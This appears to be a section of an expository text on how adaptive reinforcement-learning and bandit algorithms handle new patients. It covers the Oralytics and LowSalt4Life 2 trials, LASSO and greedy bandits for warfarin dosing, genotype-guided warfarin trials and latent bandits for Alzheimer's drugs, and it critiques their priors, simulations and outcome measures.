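Oralytics, a phone app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth, used a single model to make decisions for everybody, whereas most HeartSteps patients had their own copy of the algorithm. Later Oralytics patients started with what the model had learned from earlier ones. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven patients, which left 72 for analysis.

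Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, shortly before the patient's usual brushing times, a contextual bandit decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a small gift. The brushing score was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. The reward was this score minus a penalty for sending a prompt to someone who had recently received many.

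### Why all patients shared one model

Each patient provides only 140 decisions, and brushing is erratic. At 48% of decision times in the trial the score was zero. The designers set the noise variance at 3,878, which means that a single score typically misses its prediction by about 62 seconds. If the app sends a prompt at half of one patient's decision times, the estimated effect of a prompt after 70 days has a standard error of about

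62 × √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 10.5 seconds

Even by the last day, one patient's data would be too noisy to detect the effect of a prompt that adds five seconds of brushing. Pooling data from 72 such patients reduces the standard error of the average effect to about 1.2 seconds.

The drawback of a shared policy is that the algorithm can't learn anything about a patient as an individual. It models the effect of a prompt as f(s)·β, as HeartSteps does, but with the same weights β for everyone. The features f(s) are the time of day, the patient's average brushing score over the past week, the share of recent decision times with a prompt, whether the patient opened the app the day before, and a constant.

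*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulations the team used to make this choice before the trial. They built simulated patients from an earlier study in which 31 people used a similar toothbrush. That study had no prompts, so the team had to make up the effects of prompting. In all 12 versions of the simulation, full pooling gave a higher average score than separate algorithms, by between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. For patients at the 25th percentile, full pooling did better in 11 of the 12. The team did not test partial pooling.

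### The first fifteen patients

About five patients joined every two weeks. At that rate, 25 patients have finished by the time the fiftieth starts, and another 25 are, on average, halfway through, so the model has data from about 5,250 decisions. It has no data when the first patient starts, so staggered recruitment means the cold start mainly affects those who join first.

The algorithm used only its prior to choose prompts until the first Sunday update after the fifteenth patient had started. The designers expected this to take about five weeks. The algorithm updated its model every week during this phase but did not use these updates to choose prompts. The first patients would spend about half of their 70 days in this phase, and the fifteenth would spend at most a week.

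In further simulations, the team ended the phase after the fifth patient instead. The average scores differed by at most 0.16 seconds, and neither version was consistently better. Waiting for fifteen patients therefore seems to have done the first ones almost no harm. But the results could also mean that the algorithm's choices made little difference to the simulated patients, regardless of when it began to learn.

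### A prior from nine people

The prior came from a pilot in which nine patients used an early version of the algorithm for 35 days. Trella and colleagues fitted a separate regression with 15 weights to each patient's 70 decisions. They set the prior much as in HeartSteps, giving unimportant features a mean of zero and half the standard deviation, but counted a feature as important if its average standardised effect was larger than 0.15 in either direction. The table shows the weights for the effect of a prompt, in seconds of brushing.

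| Feature | Pilot: mean of nine estimates | Pilot: standard deviation | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening rather than morning | −2 | 23 | 0 | 12 |
| Recent brushing | 1 | 65 | 0 | 33 |
| Recent prompts | −17 | 69 | 0 | 35 |
| Opened the app the day before | 53 | 56 | 53 | 56 |
| Constant (basic effect) | −57 | 35 | 0 | 17 |

The last row is an exception to the rule. The basic effect had the largest standardised value of the five, but it was negative, which would mean that prompts make people brush less. The team considered this scientifically implausible and treated the effect as unimportant.

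The team had good reason to distrust a figure based on nine people, but the 53 seconds for opening the app came from the same nine regressions. For a patient who had opened the app, with both weekly averages at 0, the pilot estimate of a prompt's effect is the sum of the two numbers, 53 − 57, or roughly −5 seconds when calculated before rounding. By keeping the 53 and discarding the −57, the team gave the algorithm a prior under which a prompt adds 53 seconds for such a patient, which nothing in the pilot supports. Setting both means to zero would have been more consistent.

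The error probably did little damage, because the prior on the app weight is very wide. If the chance of a prompt is 50%, this prior counts for about as much as five decisions made on days after a patient opened the app. The prior on the basic effect counts for about 54 decisions, which fifteen patients provide in two days and a single patient in 27. Pooling patients' data therefore corrects a bad prior quickly once the algorithm is allowed to use the data.

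### The first prompt

Plain Thompson sampling would send a prompt with the probability, under the prior, that its effect is positive. Take a morning decision with both weekly averages at 0. The team scaled these averages to run from −1 to 1, so 0 stands for a brushing score of about 90 and prompts at half of recent decision times. If the patient opened the app the day before, the effect has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of √(56² + 17²) = 58.5. The probability that it is positive is

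Φ(53 / 58.5) = 0.82

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the patient did not open the app, the mean is zero and the probability is 0.50.

The deployed algorithm replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the effect x is positive with a smooth curve,

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 3e^(−0.515x))

and sends the prompt with the average value of ρ(x) under current beliefs. The curve keeps every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. It also prevents small differences in the data from causing large jumps in the probabilities, so a repeat of the trial would produce similar decisions. The curve rises from nearly 0.2 to nearly 0.8 within about ten seconds on either side of zero, which is narrow compared with the uncertainty in the prior. For the first decisions, the limits therefore matter much more than the smoothing. (The design document also gives the constant 3 as 5 in one place, which would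 change the results below by little more than 0.01.)

| Morning decision | Plain Thompson sampling | Deployed algorithm | Plain Thompson sampling with the pilot's basic effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages at 0, app opened | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Both averages at 0, app not opened | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A real patient's first day | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

No new patient is in either of the first two situations. On the first day, the software records no brushing, no prompts and no use of the app, which puts both averages at −1 and multiplies the 53 seconds by zero. The only positive finding the team took from the pilot about when to prompt therefore had no influence on the first decision whether to prompt a patient, which was close to a coin toss. If the team had not discarded the negative basic effect, plain Thompson sampling would have sent the first prompt to about one patient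 in six.

### A third of a second

After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked whether pooling had been worthwhile. They fitted a model to each of the 72 patients, simulated the whole trial 500 times with the real starting dates, and compared the shared algorithm with 72 separate ones.

| | Full pooling | No pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brushing score | 69.724 | 69.375 |
| Score at the 25th percentile | 43.049 | 43.024 |

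Pooling raised the mean by 0.35 seconds per brushing session, or 0.5%. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the gain is real within the simulation, but a third of a second seems unlikely to affect dental health. At the 25th percentile, the difference is smaller than its standard error. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the figures support only the weaker claim that it was slightly better on average than the alternative.

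An average over 70 days may understate the benefit of pooling at the start, when a separate algorithm has no data of its own. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which gave earlier guidelines for such trials, recommended also reporting the average reward up to successive points in time to show how fast an algorithm learns. The comparison above omits this measure, the one that would show how much pooling helps a new patient.

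A more serious problem is that the simulator excluded harmful prompts. Whenever the fitted model implied that a prompt would reduce a patient's next brushing score, the simulator set the effect to zero, because the team considered a negative effect nonsensical. The simulation therefore contained no patients who react badly to a treatment that helps most others, and these are the patients for whom full pooling is most dangerous. The team made the same assumption in the pre-trial simulations and when they set the prior. The assumption may well be right for reminders to brush, but the only earlier data on prompts suggested the opposite, and none of these simulations could have shown that it was wrong.

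### What the algorithm learned

Trella and colleagues also applied the resampling method from HeartSteps to 16 combinations of features, to check whether the algorithm had learned anything. They found good evidence that it had learned to send prompts in the evening to patients who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. They found similar evidence that it had learned not to send prompts in the morning to patients who had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. For poor brushers in the morning, an apparent rise in the benefit of prompts was consistent with chance.

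These results conflict with the prior, which favoured prompts for people who had just used the app. The two situations also differ in brushing, time of day and number of prompts, so the results don't isolate the effect of opening the app. They do show that the shared model could move away from its prior.

The team does not appear to have published the trial's primary results. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registry entries, lists the trial as complete since February 2025, with the change in brushing after each decision as its primary outcome. The primary analysis will compare moments with and without a prompt. It can show whether prompts work, but not whether patients did better because an algorithm chose the moments.

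The team had announced the second phase for spring 2025, but it started in January 2026 and is due to end in September 2027, according to the registry copy in Decentrialz's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial will randomise 230 adults to ordinary instruction, either alone or with the digital coaching, for 19 weeks. This should show whether the whole package improves brushing, but it can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the rest of the package, because no group gets prompts at random.

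All patients in the second phase first use the toothbrush for two weeks with ordinary instructions. If the algorithm uses the brushing data from those weeks, it will have a record of how a new patient brushes before it makes its first decision, instead of a brushing average of zero.

### Fallback rules and monitoring

A shared model creates a shared point of failure, because one fault can affect everybody's treatment on the same day. The Oralytics team also couldn't repair the algorithm freely during the trial, since they had registered its design in advance. They therefore specified three fallback rules:

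1. If a phone does not receive new decisions, it uses the last ones it received.
2. If the system cannot compute the decisions, it sends each prompt with probability 0.5.
3. If a patient's data are missing or malformed, the system stores them but does not learn from them.

The first rule works because the system computes a schedule for the full 70 days every morning, and the phone collects it when the patient opens the app. The first day of the schedule uses the patient's current features. The rest of the first two weeks uses the latest known brushing average and assumes the patient has not opened the app. After that, each prompt has a probability of 0.5. A patient who never opens the app again still gets prompts, but the treatment gradually returns to a cold start.

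The system needed all three rules. Two outages of two days each affected 23 and 24 patients, whose phones continued with their old schedules. On three days the system could not read its database, and between one and five patients got random prompts. On eight days it left one patient's data out of the learning. For a new patient, random prompting is almost the same as following the prior, with a prompt probability of 0.50 instead of 0.49. It is an acceptable fallback only because sending a prompt and not sending one are both safe. In a drug trial, the fallback would have to be standard care.

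*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team watched for such faults. Software checks sorted problems into three levels. Red problems threatened patients or the scientific value of the data, such as far too many or too few prompts. Yellow problems prevented the algorithm from learning or personalising properly. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers. The team only needed to record green problems for the later analysis.

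Recruiting more patients caused one yellow fault, because the software exceeded a limit on requests per minute and received empty replies, so it couldn't work out a patient's current features. Clinic staff spotted another fault when they noticed that only a small fraction of patients had prompts scheduled. A central program had stopped waiting before it received all the schedules and had sent out blank ones. The team classed this fault as green, although some patients got no prompts until the engineers fixed it on the next business day.

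By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults. But the checks that Trella and colleagues describe cover the number of prompts, the data and the software. None would raise an alarm if prompted patients brushed less, so a harmful prior could have passed them all.

### LowSalt4Life 2: two months before any learning

LowSalt4Life 2 tested an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a patient arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the phone may send a notification, and the reward is 1 if the patient opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. Half of the patients used the app alone, and half also received notifications. For the first two months, the app sent this second group a notification at 80% of visits, whatever the circumstances.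 After that, half of the notification group continued this way, and the other half moved to a Thompson sampling algorithm that updated each patient's policy at two and four months.

The team had practical reasons for the delay. They expected only two to four visits per patient each week, a yes-or-no reward carries little information, and each update required a lot of computation. Over eight weeks, each patient would have 16 to 32 decisions, with no notification sent for only about three to six of them. The fixed 80% notification probability is also not ideal for learning, because under the p(1 − p) rule from HeartSteps, each decision contributes 0.16 of a full observation, compared with 0.25 at even odds.

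The algorithm used weakly informative priors, which are centred on zero and keep the estimates within a sensible range rather than carrying over findings from an earlier study. In a small dataset, every patient who received a notification in cold weather might happen to open the app, and an ordinary logistic regression would then push the estimated effect towards infinity. The priors pull such estimates back towards zero, more strongly for complicated combinations of features than for simple effects. The model also used partial pooling.

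Some cold starts remained. For example, a trial that begins in summer has no data on cold weather, but the algorithm still needs a probability for the first cold day. The team's rule was to use the nearest category with data, such as "cool", or to average over the categories already seen. This is sensible for weather, because neighbouring categories are likely to resemble each other, but it would be much riskier for a choice between drugs.

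Gonzalez and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations against a simple model and a very complicated one. When circumstances did not change the effect of a notification, the simple model did best and their algorithm came second. When circumstances changed the effect a lot, their algorithm did about as well as the complicated model and much better than the simple one. They ran the complicated model on only five simulated datasets per setting because each run took over 14 days. The simulations support the way the algorithm builds its model, but did not test the priors or the two-month delay separately.

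### What the delay costs and what it protects

In Oralytics the delay ended for the whole trial after the fifteenth patient, whereas in LowSalt4Life 2 every patient waited two months. Even the last person to join had to wait, although the researchers by then had data from hundreds of others. This spreads the burden of the cold start evenly, but later patients don't benefit from earlier patients' data until their own third month.

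How much they lose depends on how good the fixed policy is. Suppose a notification raises the chance of opening the app from 20% to 30% at half of a patient's visits and makes no difference at the others. Over 32 visits, sending notifications with 80% probability loses only about a third of one app opening compared with the best policy. The patient also gets about 13 useless notifications. This reward does not count them, but the patient may learn from them to ignore the useful ones. If notifications made a patient less likely to open the app, the same 80% would be a poor choice, and nothing would correct it for two months.

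In return, the delay protects the trial's main comparison. *LowSalt4Life*, the registry copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, states that the primary and secondary outcomes come from the first two months, before the algorithm starts learning, so a fault in the algorithm, a bad prior or an erratic early update cannot affect them. The fixed probability also produces data free of confounding, as in the first HeartSteps study, which gives the first update a sound basis.

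The same arrangement means that the primary results cannot show whether learning helped. The only evidence on that comes from months three to six, when the learning group and the fixed-policy group ran side by side. This comparison is a fairer test of an adaptive algorithm than either phase of Oralytics provides, because both groups received notifications. However, the registry lists the outcomes from that period as exploratory, and opening an app is only a proxy for eating less salt. Patients who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app because they no longer need it, and the algorithm would wrongly count that as failure.

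The registry copy lists the trial as completed with 410 patients, but the researchers do not appear to have published its results on salt intake or on the learning algorithm. An earlier eight-week pilot, *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, had mixed results. Patients with the app reduced their salt intake more by two measures, an estimate from urine samples and a food questionnaire. Two other measures of salt intake showed no significant difference, and neither did blood pressure. The case for the fixed 80% policy was therefore uncertain, and so was how well the delayed start protected patients, since they followed that policy while they waited.

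## Warfarin dosing: predicting a new patient's response from measured features

Doctors who prescribe the blood thinner warfarin also begin with a fixed policy. They usually start patients on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over several weeks, guided by the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots. The usual target is an INR of 2 to 3, because lower values carry a risk of stroke and higher ones a risk of bleeding. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients, so 5 mg is far too much for some and far too little for others. *Online Decision Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (Bastani and Bayati, 2020) cites an estimate that inappropriate doses lead to nearly 43,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States.

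Part of this variation can be predicted before the first dose. Older and lighter people tend to need less warfarin. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) also lists smoking and other medications, such as amiodarone, which slows the breakdown of warfarin, and rifampin, which speeds it up. Two genes also affect the dose. CYP2C9 codes for the enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1 codes for the protein that warfarin blocks. Together with clinical variables, these genes account for nearly 60% of the variation in dose, according to the review *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*.

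### Learning about features instead of individuals

A patient needs a first dose of warfarin only once, so every patient is new to the algorithm. It can't learn about a patient from repeated decisions, as HeartSteps could, so it has to learn how patients' features relate to their response to each dose. The model is linear, as in the first section, with a separate list of weights for each dose. Suppose an 80-year-old takes amiodarone and carries a VKORC1 variant, and no earlier patient had this combination. The algorithm can still make a prediction by adding up the effects it has learned from earlier patients who were old, took amiodarone or carried the variant. The prediction is good only if these effects are additive and the model includes the features that matter.

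The drawback of this approach is the number of weights it has to estimate, which is 279 for 93 features and three doses. Ordinary regression can't estimate the weights for a dose until at least 93 patients have received it. Bastani and Bayati point out that existing algorithms may choose doses more or less at random until then.

### The LASSO bandit, step by step

Bastani and Bayati designed the LASSO bandit, which they first circulated in 2015, to shorten this phase. LASSO is a form of regression that chooses the weights to minimise

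average squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty λ pushes a weight to exactly zero unless its feature improves the predictions enough. A high λ gives a simple model with few features, which is safer when there are few patients to learn from. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Forced samples.** At times fixed in advance, it gives each dose to a set number of patients, whatever their features. With three doses and one patient per dose in each round, the forced patients are numbers 1–3, 4–6, 10–12, 22–24, 46–48 and so on, with ever longer gaps.
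2. **Two estimators.** For each dose it keeps two sets of weights. The forced-sample estimate uses only the forced patients, who are few but a fair cross-section. The all-sample estimate uses everyone who received the dose, which is far more people, but the algorithm picked most of them because the dose looked right for them.
3. **Choice rule.** For every other patient, it predicts the reward of each dose from the forced samples and discards any dose that falls more than h/2 below the best, where h is a margin set by the designers. Among the remaining doses, it picks the one with the highest all-sample prediction.
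4. **Update.** It adds the outcome to the data and lowers the λ of the all-sample estimate in proportion to √((ln t + ln d)/t), where t is the number of patients so far and d the number of features. With 93 features, this λ falls by 87% between patient 10 and patient 1,000, which lets more features into the model.

Suppose h is 0.2, and the forced-sample estimates of the chance that each dose is right for a patient are 50% for low, 45% for medium and 5% for high. This rules out the high dose. If the all-sample estimates are 40% for low and 55% for medium, the patient gets the medium dose.

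The forced samples prevent the algorithm from permanently abandoning a dose that did badly with its first few patients.

Bastani and Bayati prove that regret is at most of order

s₀² (ln T + ln d)²

for T patients, where s₀ is the number of features that really affect the outcome. For 5,000 patients, going from 93 features to 10,000 doesn't even double this bound if s₀ stays the same. For the OLS bandit, a similar algorithm that uses ordinary regression, merely doubling the number of features makes the bound about five times as large. The advantage disappears if every feature matters, because s₀ then equals d.

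The proof needs many more forced patients than the schedule above provides. If the least common dose is clearly best for 13% of patients, it requires over 600 forced patients per dose in the first round, or about 1,850 in all. The proof therefore guarantees nothing for the first thousand patients, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do better.

### The test on patient records

Bastani and Bayati used the records of 5,528 patients, collected by 21 research groups in nine countries, whose doctors had eventually found the right dose. They divided these doses into low (under 3 mg a day, 33% of patients), medium (3 to 7 mg, 54%) and high (over 7 mg, 13%). The algorithm received 93 features of each patient, chose a dose group, and then received feedback only on whether the choice was right. They repeated this with the patients in ten random orders. They compared the algorithm with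 the doctors' fixed policy of starting everyone on a medium dose, which is right for 54% of patients.

The LASSO bandit began to outperform the fixed dose after about 200 patients. The OLS bandit needed more than 1,500, and two UCB algorithms were still doing worse than the fixed dose after 5,000. LASSO's advantage over OLS surprised the researchers, because the consortium that assembled the data had found that ordinary regression predicts the dose better than LASSO when fitted to all the records. LASSO's simpler model does better only while data are scarce, as they are at a cold start.

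The 200 patients measure the cold start that remains even with good features. The comparison appears to use the share of wrong doses among all patients so far. If so, the algorithm was already choosing better than the doctors before patient 200, and by then its better choices had offset its early mistakes. But the patients who benefited were different from those who had received the wrong doses.

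The number also depends on how the researchers group the doses. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) grouped the same doses differently, and its most common group was right for only 27.9% of patients, which makes a fixed dose much easier to beat.

A more basic limitation, which Bastani and Bayati acknowledge, is that warfarin dosing isn't truly a bandit problem. Doctors find the right dose within weeks, whatever dose they start with. Without exploring, a clinic could start its first 200 patients on 5 mg, record the doses they ended up on, and learn more than the algorithm did. It could also begin with a policy learned from existing records, as in *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024), although confounded records can mislead, as the blood-pressure case will show. The figure of 200 is more relevant to choices such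 as which chemotherapy drug to give, where nobody finds out how the patient would have done on another drug.

### Serious misdosing

Clinicians told Bastani and Bayati they worried that an algorithm could give a low dose to a patient who needs a high one. A doctor who always starts with a medium dose is never wrong by more than one dose group. The table shows the results across 5,000 patients.

| Right dose | Share of patients | Bandit gave low | Bandit gave medium | Bandit gave high |
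|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

Overall, the bandit was right for about 65% of patients, compared with 54% for the fixed dose. The bandit was off by two dose groups for 0.7% of patients, or about 36 people, while the fixed dose was never off by two. The bandit still does better if an error of two groups is less than about 16 times as bad as an error of one. Whether a stroke or a major bleed is that much worse than a few weeks of slightly wrong doses is a medical judgement, which the reward in this test left out by counting every wrong dose equally.

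The gains were also uneven. Most went to patients who needed a low dose, all of whom the fixed policy would have overdosed. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bandit gave the right dose to only 7% and a low dose to 3%, which is worse than what the doctors would have done. About 9% of all patients needed a medium dose and would have received it from a doctor, but the bandit gave them a low or high dose.

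Forced sampling causes some of the serious errors. Under the schedule above, it sets the dose for 33 of the first 5,000 patients, including 21 of the first 200. Given how common each dose is, about 5 of the 33 would get a high dose when they needed a low one, or the reverse, even if their features made the right dose obvious. Bastani and Bayati concede that exploring on a fixed schedule may be unethical in medicine.

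A better reward would at least discourage such errors outside the forced samples. *Catching a Moving Subspace* (2026), which still uses simulated warfarin patients as a benchmark, scores each choice by its distance from the right dose.

### When varied patients make exploration unnecessary

An algorithm could also skip deliberate exploration and always give the treatment that currently looks best. As the first section explained, this greedy approach can abandon a good drug after one early failure. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, found that differences between patients can prevent this. If drug A looks better for older patients and drug B for younger ones, both drugs stay in use because patients of both kinds keep arriving.

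The condition they call covariate diversity makes this precise. For every list of weights u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[x xᵀ · 1(x·u ≥ 0)]

must be at least some positive number λ₀. Here x lists a patient's features and u stands for the estimated difference between the two drugs, so x·u ≥ 0 picks out the patients for whom A looks at least as good. The condition means that, however wrong the current estimates are, these patients still vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. With two arms, covariate diversity and a linear reward, the regret of the greedy algorithm grows only as log T, which is as slow as any algorithm can guarantee.

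The condition fails if the model has an intercept, a part of the effect that is the same for every patient. A few bad results can then make A look worse by the same amount for all patients, so nobody gets it again. This is a serious restriction because one drug is often better than another on average. The guarantee also doesn't extend to three or more arms.

In simulations with two arms and 10,000 patients, the greedy algorithm beat Thompson sampling and UCB when the model had no intercept. Adding an intercept made it do very poorly on average, because in some runs it settled permanently on the wrong policy.

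Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-First, which starts greedy and regularly checks whether each arm is still being assigned to a varied enough set of patients. If not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. In the simulations with an intercept, it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs when the competing algorithms had a correct prior and 139 when they had a wrong one, and it had the lowest regret of all the methods. In a clinic, the switch could also alert doctors, who could then decide whether to test the neglected treatment or drop it.

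On the warfarin data, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret, but it never gave anyone the high dose. About 700 patients needed that dose and would all have started on too low a dose. The algorithm still scored well because these patients were a small minority and the reward weighted all dosing errors equally. Bastani and colleagues note that it would do badly if errors with these patients were penalized more heavily, and that exploring algorithms would eventually outperform it with more patients.

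Later theory narrows down when greedy choices are safe. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that they come close to the best possible regret when patients are diverse enough. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) suggests that success requires both diverse patients and a reward that follows a formula with a fixed set of parameters, such as a linear one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) finds that, without patient features, greedy choices typically have a real chance of failing permanently.

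Even where the greedy algorithm works, it removes only deliberate exploration. The version that Bastani and colleagues analyse starts with all weights at zero and breaks ties at random. They acknowledge that its choices are essentially random until each arm has had at least as many patients as there are features. With the warfarin features, that takes at least 279 patients, more than the LASSO bandit needed to outperform the doctors.

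### One feature in the International Stroke Trial

A simpler way to use features is to run a separate bandit for each type of patient. *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials* (Varatharajah and Berry, 2022) did this with data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomised 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The only feature was whether the patient had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and success meant being discharged from hospital alive within two weeks.

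The records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. To fill the gaps, Varatharajah and Berry calculated each treatment's success rate among all patients with the same heart condition, and drew simulated outcomes from those rates. They defined the "best treatment" for a patient as the one with the highest rate in that group. The trial's randomisation protects these rates from confounding, but the highest of four similar rates may be highest by chance, in which case the bandit is rewarded for finding a difference that exists only in the simulation.

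The paper reports a gain of 72.63% over random assignment, meaning that 72.63% fewer patients failed to get the "best" treatment. Random assignment among four treatments misses it for 75% of patients. Thompson sampling missed it for about 21% with the heart feature and about 27% without it.

That difference doesn't show that the feature helped. The two versions ran in different simulations, and atrial fibrillation had no effect on the outcome in the one without the feature. Regret relative to random assignment was almost identical, at 11.0% with the feature and 11.2% without it. A fair test would run both versions on the same simulated patients.

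Using a separate bandit for each type of patient also multiplies the cold-start problem, because each bandit starts with no data. Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 types, and even this very large trial would provide only about 19 patients per type. A linear model with the same features needs 11 weights per treatment, and every patient who receives a treatment helps estimate all of its weights.

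### Randomised trials of genotype-guided dosing

None of these algorithms was used to treat patients, but two randomised trials tested the underlying idea that measured features can improve a new patient's first doses. Both used fixed formulas, not bandits, to choose the doses for the first five days. Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues (2013) report the European trial, EU-PACT, in *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Warfarin*, and Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) report the American trial, COAG, in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*. The main outcome in both was the percentage of time patients spent in the target INR range.

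| | EU-PACT | COAG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 455 | 1,015 |
| Comparison group | Standard starting doses | Formula with clinical features only |
| Period | First 12 weeks | First 4 weeks |
| Time in range with genotype | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Time in range in comparison group | 60.3% | 45.4% |
| Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | 7.0 (3.3 to 10.6) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In EU-PACT, patients given genotype-guided doses also reached the target range sooner, after a median of 21 days instead of 29, and had fewer episodes of excessive anticoagulation.

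The comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement between EU-PACT and COAG. EU-PACT compared a feature-based formula with one standard regimen, whereas COAG tested what genetic data add when the doctor already uses age, body size and other drugs. The meta-analysis *Pharmacogenetics-Based versus Conventional Dosing of Warfarin* fits this explanation, since genotype-guided dosing increased time in range by 5.6 points compared with fixed doses but showed no clear benefit over other dosing methods. The only clinical method compared with the LASSO bandit was also a fixed dose, so the bandit's success doesn't show that a clinic needs genetic data.

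COAG also casts doubt on the reward in the bandit test. Its genetic formula predicted the eventual dose about as well as earlier studies had suggested, with an average error of 1.3 mg a day for the starting dose. But patients' INR control didn't improve. Doctors measure the INR and correct the dose within days, so a more accurate first dose may have little effect on INR control over the following month.

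In COAG, the effect of genotype-guided dosing differed between Black patients and the others. Among the 255 Black patients in the analysis, those with genotype-guided doses spent 35.2% of the time in range, compared with 43.5% for those on the clinical formula. Kimmel and colleagues estimated an adjusted difference of −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −15.0 to −2.0), or about two days less in range over the period measured. Black patients in the genotype group also took longer to reach the range and were more likely to have INRs above it. For the other 700 patients, the difference was +2.8 points (−1.0 to 6.6). Weighted by group size, the two differences almost cancel out, so the trial's overall result doesn't show them.

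The formulas included race as a yes-or-no feature, which can correct the average dose for a group but can't show which members carry a particular variant. The genetic formula used two variants of CYP2C9, *2 and *3, and one of VKORC1. The review *Cardiovascular precision medicine* lists five others that matter for patients of African ancestry but are missing from the usual formulas: CYP2C9 *5, *6, *8 and *11, and a nearby variant, rs12777823. If a formula includes only *2 and *3, it doses a carrier of *8 as if they broke warfarin down normally, so the recommended dose is too high. This would account for the high INRs. It may also explain why the clinical formula did better, since its dose didn't depend on whether a patient had *2 or *3.

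Kimmel and colleagues caution that the racial difference could be due to chance, though they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference. Another weakness is that genetic results arrived too late for the first dose in 55% of the genotype group. This probably mattered little, because having the results would have changed those patients' early doses by only about 0.1 mg a day on average.

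EU-PACT could not have detected the problem because nearly 99% of its patients were white, according to the American College of Cardiology's *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014). A later trial, GIFT, had a clearer positive result. The review *Warfarin* reports that 10.8% of GIFT's genotype-guided patients died or had a major bleed, an INR of 4 or more, or a clot, compared with 14.7% of those dosed by a clinical formula. But only 6% of GIFT's patients were Black, according to *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*. The evidence that genotyping improves dosing therefore comes mostly from white patients. The 2016 update to the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) prescribing guideline added rs12777823 and made its recommendations specific to ancestry.

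Unlike the formula in COAG, a bandit can revise its weights as results come in, but it can't learn the effect of a variant that nobody measures. Even if the clinic tests for the variant, LASSO may set the variant's weight to zero at first, because a feature that matters only to a minority does little to improve the average prediction. Learning about a small group also takes longer. If the algorithm needs 200 patients from a group that makes up 6% of the clinic's intake, it will have to treat about 3,300 patients in all.

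## Alzheimer's drugs: matching a new patient to known types of response

If nobody has measured the trait that determines which drug suits a patient, the patient's responses to the drugs they try may still reveal it. This matters most in chronic diseases, where doctors often try one drug after another. The usual drugs for Alzheimer's disease ease the symptoms without curing it, and it takes weeks or months to see whether one helps, so a patient can try only a handful.

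A latent bandit assumes that every patient belongs to one of a few hidden types, and that past records show how each type responds to each drug. The algorithm then only has to work out the new patient's type. HeartSteps, by contrast, treated the differences between patients as continuous. Mwai built much of a 2025 doctoral thesis on latent bandits, with Alzheimer's as the main example. (Mwai's earlier papers appeared under the name Kinyanjui.)

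### What one failure reveals

The algorithm updates its beliefs about the type with Bayes' rule:

P(type given results) ∝ P(type) × product over trials of P(result given drug and type)

Suppose two types are equally common. Drug A works in 80% of trials in the first type and 20% in the second, and drug B works in 30% and 70%. If a new patient tries A and it fails, the probability of the first type falls to

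0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

| Results so far | Probability of first type | Expected success of A | Expected success of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| A fails | 0.20 | 32% | 62% |
| A fails twice | 0.06 | 24% | 68% |
| A fails, then B fails | 0.37 | 42% | 55% |

When A fails, B's expected chance of success rises from 50% to 62%, although the patient has never taken B. With separate uniform priors for the two drugs, it would have stayed at 50%.

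The Thompson sampling version, from *Latent Bandits Revisited* (2020), draws a type from the current probabilities and selects the best drug for that type. After one failure of A, the patient gets B with probability 0.8. The first drug is still equally likely to be A or B, because the types are equally likely until a result or a measured feature provides evidence about the patient's type.

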